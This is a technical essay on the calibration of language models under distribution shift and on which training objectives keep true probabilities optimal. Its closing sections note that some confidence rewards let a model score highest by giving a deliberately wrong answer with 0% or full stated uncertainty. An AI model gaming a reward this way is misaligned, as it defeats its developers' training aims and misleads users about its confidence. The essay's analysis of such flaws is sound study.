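The expected training loss weights each context $c$ by $P(c)$, its probability in training. If $P(c)$ is zero, the model's forecast in that context doesn't affect the loss. Suppose two models agree on every context that can occur in training, but after a prompt in an invented language, which has zero probability in training, one gives some word 99% and the other gives it 1%. Their expected losses are equal, so if one minimizes the loss, the other does too.

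Training on ordinary text also shapes a model's predictions after prompts unlike that text, because the network uses the same parameters for all contexts. Those predictions depend on the architecture, the initial parameter values and the patterns that training happened to find, but the training loss doesn't measure their accuracy. Most long contexts from the training distribution are missing from the corpus too, but developers can use held-out text to test the model on such contexts.

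### A bound for rare contexts

For contexts that are rare in training but not absent, a low excess loss still gives a guarantee. Let $U(c)$ be the probability of context $c$ in use, and let $D_c$ be the excess loss in that context. Suppose that no context is more than $w$ times as common in use as in training. Then

$$\sum_c U(c)\, D_c = \sum_c \frac{U(c)}{P(c)}\, P(c)\, D_c \le w \sum_c P(c)\, D_c$$

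The inequality holds because no $D_c$ is negative. So if the true probabilities of the next token, given the context, are the same in use as in training, the average excess loss in use is at most $w$ times the average excess loss in training.

Suppose 0.1% of the training text is in one language, and somebody uses the model only in that language, on the same kinds of text. Then $w$ is 1,000, and an average excess of 0.001 nats in training guarantees only that the excess in use is at most 1 nat. This worst case happens when the model makes all of its errors in that language. As before, an excess of 1 nat puts almost no limit on how far off the probabilities can be. If only 10% of the use is in that language, $w$ is 100 and the bound is 0.1 nats.

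An average excess loss of 0.001 nats per token is also optimistic, because a model's excess is larger than that whenever another model's average loss is lower by more than 0.001 nats per token.

The ratio applies to whole contexts, so it can grow quickly with their length. If users write in a way that makes each token 1.1 times as probable as it is in training, a 100-token context is about 13,800 times as probable. The bound gets looser as this ratio grows, even if the model's errors are no larger in that style than in any other.

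### Why calibration doesn't carry over in the same way

The model that always gives "sofa" 0.7 is calibrated if half of the passages mention a living room (true probability 0.9) and half don't (0.5). If 90% of the passages in use mention one, "sofa" follows 86% of the time, and the forecast is 16 points too low. The calibration error was zero before the change, and no context became more than 1.8 times as common, so no multiple of the old error can bound the new one.

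The model's errors of 0.2 in either direction cancel on the training mix of passages, but they no longer cancel when the mix changes. Excess losses can't cancel because they are never negative, so the bound holds for them. The excess rises from 0.102 to 0.113 nats, well under the limit of 1.8 × 0.102 ≈ 0.184 nats. On the new mix, 0.070 nats of the excess is calibration loss, which post-processing could remove if there were data from that mix to fit it on.

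A model that gives 0.9 with a living room and 0.5 without stays calibrated under any mix of the two. For a yes/no outcome $y$, a forecast $f$ and any function $\eta$ of the forecast, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}\left[(y - f)\,\eta(f)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(y - f)\,\eta(f)\,\frac{U(c)}{P(c)}\right]$$

The right side is the expression that defines multicalibration (calibration within each of many groups), except that the ratio of the two probabilities replaces the group. If the ratio is constant within each group, as it is here, a model calibrated in every group is also calibrated in use.

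If the model is only approximately multicalibrated, the bound depends on $w$ again. Dividing the ratio by $w$ gives a weight between 0 and 1, which can be treated as partial membership in a group. If the average in the definition is at most $\alpha$ for all such groups, the calibration error in use is at most $w\alpha$. When $w$ is 1,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 guarantees nothing, because the bound is 1.

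Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a statistical method in *Universal adaptability*. Researchers often have outcomes for one population and want the average outcome in another. The standard approach, propensity scoring, estimates how much more common each kind of person is in the target population and reweights the data accordingly. This has to be repeated for every target. Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if averaging its predictions over any target population is about as accurate as propensity scoring. They prove that a predictor has this property if its errors average to nearly zero under each of a large set of weightings. The guarantee weakens the further the actual shift is from the closest weighting in the set. They use a weaker form of multicalibration, without $\eta$, which is enough to estimate averages but not to ensure calibration.

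Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys of about 20,000 people each. The 15-year death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, mainly because the first included more old people. The researchers trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the first survey and used it to estimate mortality in the second.

| Estimate of mortality in the second survey | Error overall | Error for ages 18 to 24 |
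| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the first survey | 10.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Propensity scoring | 2.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Random forest | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Random forest, multicalibrated | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

The multicalibrated forest beat the ordinary one overall and in every one of the 12 subgroups except people over 75. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites later work in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as propensity scoring and often better.

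The choice of groups matters, however. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues exaggerated the difference between an online sample and a high-quality one. A forest corrected with decision trees had small errors when a decision tree generated the shift, but considerable errors when a logistic formula did. A language model's developers don't choose groups at all, and the theorem about large networks covers only groups that a small network can recognise.

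### When the same context has a different continuation

All of this assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of contexts changes but the probabilities of the next token in each context do not. Under concept shift, those probabilities change too. Suppose that in text written before a model's training cutoff, "The mayor is" continues with "Smith" 95% of the time and "Jones" 5%, and an election then reverses the two. The context is as common as before, so $w$ is 1. But a model with the true training probabilities now has an excess of 2.65 nats, compared with 0.49 for a model that had learned nothing about the town and gave each name 50%.

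If the page starts with a date after the training cutoff, the context never occurred in training. The model could then do better by giving "Jones" a probability above 5%, because old text shows how often towns change their mayors. Learning that pattern lowers the loss on old pages, but this doesn't ensure that the network extends the pattern to years it has never seen.

The base models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested were well calibrated on web pages from August 2026, so a newer date alone doesn't ruin calibration. Miscalibration caused by changed facts would be hard to see in an average over positions, though, because those facts probably affect only a small share of them.

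Answer keys can differ from web text. The questions in TruthfulQA are probably common on the web, but its answer key gives the correct answer where many pages repeat a misconception.

A prompt can reduce this kind of shift by showing what sort of document the model is predicting. Suppose that 10% of the pages containing a certain question are quizzes with a reliable key, and that a correctly solved example is five times as likely on such a page as on any other. After one solved example, the probability that the page is a quiz is 36%, and after three it is 93%. A model with the true conditional probabilities would shift its predictions toward the answer key as this probability rises. This may be why solved examples improved calibration in Kadavath and colleagues' tests. Nakkiran's team put five solved examples in every prompt, so their good results for base models don't cover questions without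 examples.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to concept shift by defining the groups on inputs and outcomes together. It shows that post-processing can hardly improve a predictor that is multicalibrated in this way, in any of the target distributions it covers. It also proves that this form of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, which means roughly that a forecast has the same meaning in every distribution. This is a stronger requirement than minimizing the training loss. On pages from before the election, a model gets the lowest loss by relying fully on the mayor's name, even if the name will soon be out of date.

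### Classifiers on distorted inputs

In a classic study of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration errors (ECE) across the distorted sets. A quarter of the sets had errors above the figure in the "upper quartile" columns.

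| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Average of 10 networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images gave low calibration error on clean and slightly distorted images, but the error rose steeply as the distortion got stronger. On a data set of online advertisements with some input categories replaced by random ones, temperature scaling did worse than no correction, with a median calibration error of 11.3 points against 9.7. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

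Averaging the forecasts of several separately trained networks worked best in most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A plausible reason is that networks with nearly the same forecasts on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training loss did not constrain them, which makes their average less confident.

The models tested were classifiers with a fixed list of labels and narrow training data, and the only text model among them was a small network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence about today's base models. The finding about temperature scaling seems to apply more widely, because a correction fitted on one distribution is not guaranteed to work on another.

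In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) try to solve this problem for chat models, which people apply to new tasks without correct answers to fit a temperature on. They train a small network on many tasks with known answers. For a new task, the network predicts a temperature for each prompt from the language model's internal features, and the method uses the average of these temperatures for the whole task. It slows the language model by only about 0.5%, and a version trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model also improved the calibration of the 70-billion one. Shen's team claims only that the method carries over to tasks similar to those it was trained on, so the problem remains for tasks that are very different.

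### Asking for a coin flip

Asking a model to sample from a stated distribution is a useful test because the right probabilities are known exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", finding that every model favoured heads.

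If writers who mention a single flip of a fair coin report heads 70% of the time, a base model that gives heads a 70% probability is calibrated as a predictor of text, even though the coin lands heads half the time.

Gupta's team also added a sentence stating the percentage of the time that the coin lands on heads. The base models' forecasts mostly stayed at about 60% to 80% heads. A writer who has just said that a coin lands on heads 20% of the time will presumably go on to report more tails, so 70% is probably a poor forecast of the text as well as of the coin. If 20% is right, a forecast of 70% has an expected excess loss of 0.53 nats. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. Size made no clear difference among Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by current standards.

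Showing the models a sequence of flips improved their forecasts much more than describing the coin did. Three flips already helped Llama 3.1 8B considerably, though even 100 didn't make its forecasts fully accurate. Gupta and colleagues compared the forecasts with Bayes' rule, which here means starting with some imaginary heads and tails, adding the real ones, and using the share of heads as the probability of heads on the next flip. The models roughly followed this rule, but they began from a bad starting point and gave older flips less weight.

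Such a discount could explain part of the remaining error. If, for illustration, each flip counted 90% as much as the one after it, the forecast would never be steadier than one based on about 19 flips, no matter how many the prompt contained. For a fair coin, it would typically be off by around 10 percentage points. Discounting may still help predict text, because the topic and the speaker change and recent words are often the better guide.

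Chat models have the same problem, although log loss is no longer their only training objective. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked four chat models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, 100 times for each of 101 probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B missed the stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, while a perfect sampler would miss by about 3 because 100 draws give only a rough estimate. Mentioning the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only one reduced Llama's error to 12 points, but the best wording differed between models. The same Llama model could judge fairly well whether a set of 100 flips matched a stated probability, so it had the relevant information but didn't use it when sampling.

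Xiao's team got better results with an old statistical method, rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin, and the model decides whether to keep the result. To get 20% heads, it should keep every tails and a quarter of the heads. If it keeps 45% of the heads, its keep rate is 20 points too high, but 31% of the kept flips are heads, which is only 11 points too many. The error shrinks because the decision about tails needs no randomness. Averaged over four wordings, Llama's typical error fell from about 20 points to 6.

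West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models were better than their tuned versions at producing random numbers and at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. The tuned models favoured certain choices, such as the number 7. These tasks differ from the one used by Gupta and colleagues, whose result seems to conflict with this one. Their models had to follow a sentence about a biased coin, which takes attention to instructions, and tuning improves that. Picking evenly among many numbers takes a spread-out forecast, which tuning tends to narrow.

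More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 15 distributions and found that they sampled poorly. *UnpredictaBench* (June 2026) distinguishes models that lack a usable idea of the distribution from models that know its rough shape but keep giving the same few outputs. It reports a large gap between all of them and a true random generator. A chat model that can run code can call such a generator instead.

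### Does a large corpus leave anything outside?

One could argue that distribution shift hardly matters for models trained on trillions of tokens. That text includes exams, legal contracts, chat logs, code and many languages, so almost any prompt resembles something in it. The best evidence for this view is Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that direct replies are well calibrated, since their explanation assumes that each question set is a reasonably large part of the training distribution.

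A prompt can be inside the training distribution and still be rare, and the bound weakens in proportion to its rarity. Even for coin flips, which are common in ordinary text, the base models ignored the stated odds. A varied corpus also does nothing about concept shift. More pages that repeat a misconception, or that name a former mayor as the current one, make a model more confident in the wrong answer.

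People don't choose prompts at random. They tend to ask about things they couldn't easily look up, and some look for prompts on which a model fails. If the average excess loss is 0.001 nats, at most 0.1% of the positions in the training text can have an excess of 1 nat or more. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that still allows up to 15 billion such positions, and someone searching for failures needs to find only one.

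## Which other training objectives keep the guarantee?

Log loss has its lowest expected value at the true probabilities. To check whether another training objective shares this property, we can find the forecast that it favours on average and compare that with the truth. Suppose again that the next word is "sofa" with probability 0.7, "mat" with 0.2 and "roof" with 0.1. A model that optimised each objective perfectly would give these forecasts:

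| Objective | sofa | mat | roof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss, Brier loss or spherical loss | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Log loss with label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.663 | 0.213 | 0.123 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | 0.535 | 0.293 | 0.172 |
| Reward of 1 for a correct guess | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same reward with a KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.092 | 0.037 |
| Reward of 1 for "sofa" with a KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.037 | 0.018 |

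### Brier and spherical losses

The spherical score is $q(x)/\|q\|$, the probability the forecast gave to the token that occurred, divided by the forecast's length as a vector, $\|q\| = \sqrt{\sum_y q(y)^2}$. Its average is the length of the true distribution times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This is highest when the vectors point in the same direction, which makes them equal because the entries of each add up to 1. The true probabilities score 0.735 on average, and the overconfident forecast of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 scores 0.716.

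Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the log, Brier and spherical scores, applying each to one token at a time. Models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three data sets, and those trained with the Brier score did worst. The team suspects that log loss did better because its gradients are larger early in training. Log loss does have a larger gradient when an untrained model gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is then about −1, while the Brier loss's is about −0.00004. Common optimisers rescale their steps, which offsets part of the difference. The comparison may also favour log loss because the team kept settings that earlier researchers had chosen for it.

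The other scores did better in a second stage of training, after pretraining with log loss. Shao's team tuned Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 instructions with example replies and changed only the loss. The table shows BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, averaged over four translation tasks.

| Model | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
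| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

These gains are weak evidence of better calibration. The team generated translations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, so BLEU depends on which texts rank highest and hardly on whether their probabilities are accurate. When the team tuned a smaller translation model with the Brier or spherical score, BLEU and both of those scores improved, but the log score fell sharply.

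That can happen because a model that can't reach the shared optimum must keep some errors, and the scores weigh errors differently. Suppose a rare token has a true probability of 0.1%, but the model gives it 0.001% and adds the difference to "sofa". The excess log loss is 0.0036 nats, while the excess Brier loss is only 0.000002. Training on the Brier score therefore does very little to correct the probabilities of rare tokens. It could still produce well-calibrated top-token probabilities, since the post-processing theorem of Błasiok and colleagues covers every strictly proper loss, but BLEU doesn't measure calibration.

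### Fine-tuning on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually keeps log loss but trains on instructions with example replies, and the loss counts only the reply tokens. Log loss is still strictly proper, but the best forecast now matches the distribution of the example replies instead of that of web text.

GPT-4 wrote the replies in the data that Shao's team used, so a perfectly tuned model would be calibrated to what GPT-4 writes, including its mistakes. If none of the example replies contain "I don't know" or something similar, the tuned model will almost never produce such a reply, regardless of whether it can answer correctly.

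Huang and colleagues found that tuned versions of several open models were visibly more overconfident than the base versions on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The error depended on the tuning data. LLaMA3-8B's calibration error (ECE) was 11.3 points after tuning on Alpaca, 5.0 after Tulu3 and 3.8 after OpenHermes. They treat this as distribution shift, since the exam questions don't come from the tuning data. Tuning sets are also small, and developers often train on them several times, so the argument for calibration on text that a model sees only once no longer applies.

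### Label smoothing and focal loss

With label smoothing, the training target is no longer the token that occurred but a mixture, with weight $1-\epsilon$ on that token and $\epsilon$ spread evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary. The expected loss is the same as the ordinary log loss if the tokens came from

$$p_\epsilon(x) = (1-\epsilon)\,p(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

so the best forecast is $p_\epsilon$. With three tokens and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives 0.663, 0.213 and 0.123. The shift is known exactly, so subtracting $\epsilon/K$ and dividing by $1-\epsilon$ recovers the truth.

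With a vocabulary of 50,000, the optimum assigns 0.63 to "sofa" and 0.000002 to every impossible token. These probabilities add up to nearly 10% across the impossible tokens, so a model at the optimum would write an impossible token about one time in ten. Developers who use smoothing in pretraining would have to remove these tokens when they sample.

Huang's team applied a smoothing factor of 0.1 during fine-tuning. The table gives the calibration error on MMLU in points, without and with smoothing.

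| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3 | OpenHermes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one point. Calibration also improved on the two other tests, but on one of them two models have identical results after tuning on Alpaca, which looks like a copying error.

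An objective with the wrong optimum thus gave better calibration than one with the right optimum. The shift in the optimum can't fully explain this, at least if the test compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. At the smoothed optimum, all four shrink by nearly the same factor, so their proportions barely change. A likelier explanation is the effect of smoothing on tuning examples that the model has memorised. On these, ordinary log loss keeps falling however far the logit of the right token rises above the others. With smoothing and 50,000 tokens, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 13 and rises beyond it.

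Smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA3 less than the 8-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues argue that small models with large vocabularies can't concentrate their forecasts enough to become overconfident, and they prove a lower bound on the forecasts' entropy. The bound depends on the size of the output weights times the size of the features. With 2,048-entry vectors and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the bound drops below 0.001 nats once this product reaches 0.5, so it may not matter in practice.

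Smoothing also works with other scores, but Shao and colleagues found that a model can leave it out and score almost as well. In their example with 100 labels, a forecast without smoothing gets an average spherical score of 0.9010, compared with 0.9011 for the smoothed forecast. Under log loss, the forecast without smoothing has infinite loss. They fixed the problem with the other scores by adding a log penalty for any token whose probability falls below $\epsilon/K$.

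Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, multiplies the log loss of each prediction by $(1-q(x))^\gamma$, so tokens that the model already predicts confidently count for less. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss is at its minimum when $p(x)\,h(q(x))$ is the same for every token, where

$$h(q) = \frac{(1-q)^2}{q} - 2(1-q)\ln q$$

Solving this for the example gives a forecast of 0.535, 0.293 and 0.172, which has an expected focal loss of 0.338, compared with 0.415 for the true distribution. Focal loss therefore isn't proper, and a model that optimises it perfectly is underconfident. The tokens keep their order, and the true probabilities are proportional to $1/h(q(x))$, so post-processing can recover them from a model at the optimum. The bias may help a model that would otherwise be overconfident, as with smoothing.

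### Rewarding the right guess

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for what it writes. If the model samples one token and gets a reward of 1 when that token matches the text, its expected reward is the linear score, $\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)$. This score is highest when the model puts all its probability on "sofa".

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reward to ordinary text in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. The model writes a chain of thought about the next token, then makes one prediction and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. On the hardest positions, it predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model without a chain of thought. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the probabilities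 behind those predictions match the frequencies, and the objective pushes those probabilities towards 0 and 1.

They also tried giving a wrong prediction a partial reward equal to the probability the model assigned to it. Under this rule, a model that is certain of "roof" gets the full reward whether or not "roof" comes next. They report that the alternatives performed about as well as the original reward, so a flaw in the optimum may not show up in a short training run.

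A reward for chains of thought can also be a proper score. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought by how much it raises the log probability of the token that actually comes next:

$$r = \ln q(x \mid c, \text{thought}) - \ln \bar q(x \mid c)$$

On average, the reward is the reduction in log loss relative to $\bar q$, a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. Suppose one thought leads to the forecast 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, and another leads to the true probabilities. Sampling from the overconfident forecast gives the right token 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the true one, so a reward for right guesses favours the overconfident thought. The log reward favours the accurate thought by 0.154 nats on average.

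The training changes only how the model writes its thoughts, because the method treats the reward as a constant and applies no ordinary log loss to the prediction. Strict propriety therefore applies only to the choice among forecasts that the available thoughts lead to. Hatamizadeh's team also proves that averaging the forecasts over many thoughts gives at least as high a log score as using one thought at a time. If half of the thoughts lead to forecasts of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 and half to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, the average loss per thought is 0.920, while the averaged forecast matches the true probabilities and has a loss of 0.802.

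The method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% for continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. These figures measure accuracy, so whether the forecasts are also better calibrated is an open question.

### Rewards with a KL penalty

Developers of chat assistants often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $q_0$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is to maximise

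$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

$$q^*(x) = \frac{q_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $q_0(x) = Z\, q^*(x)\, e^{-r(x)/\beta}$ into the objective cancels the rewards and leaves

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

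Only the last term depends on $q$, and by Gibbs' inequality it is zero when $q = q^*$ and negative otherwise. The best forecast is therefore $q^*$, which is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives the true probabilities, "sofa" has a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then the weight of "sofa" is multiplied by $e^2$, or 7.39, before normalization, and its probability rises to 0.945. "Mat" and "roof" have equal rewards, so they keep their ratio of two to one. The excess log loss rises from zero to 0.30 nats. As $\beta$ grows, the optimum approaches the reference model, and as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, nearly all of the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward. The reference probabilities stay unchanged only if every output has the same reward.

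If the reward is instead 1 for a guess that matches the text, the average rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the optimum for the same $\beta$ is 0.871, 0.092 and 0.037. The penalty keeps the model from becoming completely certain, but the model is still 17 percentage points overconfident in the most likely token. Without a penalty, as in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the objective does not prevent complete certainty.

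The formula also applies to whole replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model that predicts which replies people prefer. The resulting probability of a reply combines how often people write it with how often they like it, in a proportion that depends on $\beta$, so it is not a forecast of either. Nakkiran and colleagues' reweighting also multiplies the probability of some replies by a factor, but that factor comes from minimising log loss, whereas in RLHF it comes from the reward. RLHF can therefore raise the probability of an answer that the reference model gave 70%, and that was right 70% of the time, merely because people like how it sounds.

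Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to the same optimum by another route. It defines the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $r(x) = \beta \ln \frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)}$, and takes the chance that a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ to be

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

DPO then minimises log loss on the raters' actual choices. This is a strictly proper score, but the forecast it scores is about raters' preferences, not the next token. If raters prefer "sofa" to each of the other words 73% of the time, the best fit has a reward gap of 1, and with $\beta = 0.5$ this again gives "sofa" a probability of 0.945. The next-token forecast is therefore inaccurate even though the preference forecast is accurate, which agrees with the poor answer calibration of the DPO version of Mistral-7B.

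### Rewarding an honest confidence

A proper score can also serve as the reward. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write paragraphs that help a reader make good forecasts. The reader sees the paragraph, then assigns probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, so it is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones.

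The model first has to learn to express doubt. The team sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B, then had another model summarise them and add confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples mentioned one band and 5% another, the summary would give roughly those figures. The team fine-tuned the model on these summaries, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a small neural network in place of the reader.

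Both simulated readers and people made better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with one trained to be correct, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over from trivia to science questions and biographies. The team told readers to ignore what they already knew, and better calibration in their forecasts doesn't make the paragraph's token probabilities calibrated.

Band and colleagues acknowledge that proper scores don't guarantee calibration when a model is only near the optimum, and rely on experience with classifiers instead. Their objective also includes a KL penalty, which weakens the incentive for small corrections. If the correct probability is 70%, a paragraph that leads the reader to 75% loses only 0.0064 nats of reward. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the optimum would raise the ratio of the accurate paragraph's probability to the other's by only 1.3%.

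Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence $s$, and give it the reward

$$R = a - (s - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence is $s = p$, because the second term is a Brier score. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. In the example, "sofa" with a stated 70% earns 0.49 and "mat" with 20% earns 0.04.

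The Brier score alone would not work here. For "sofa", an honest confidence has an expected score of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0. Log loss has this problem even when the reward also counts correctness. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. This happens whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Weighting correctness more heavily lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the slope of the entropy is unbounded as the probability approaches zero. Damani's team therefore requires a bounded score, although the unbounded penalty is harmless for next-token prediction.

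They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table shows accuracy and the calibration error of the stated confidence, both on HotpotQA and averaged over six other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other accuracy | Other error |
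| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

An error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

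This reward calibrates only the stated confidence. Since $p^2$ is highest for the likeliest answer, the best model always answers "sofa" and states 70% confidence. If we sampled 50 replies, they would all agree, so the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measure would be 100% for an answer that is right 70% of the time. Damani and colleagues measured the answer tokens' probabilities in a model they had rewarded only for correctness, and found an error of 36 points on HotpotQA. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer in its chain of thought, so the answer tokens are nearly certain when it writes them.

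*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares an entropy-based reward with a Brier reward for the model's stated uncertainty. That Brier reward has no separate term for correctness, so a model that answers wrongly on purpose and states 100% uncertainty gets the maximum of 1, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.79 on average.
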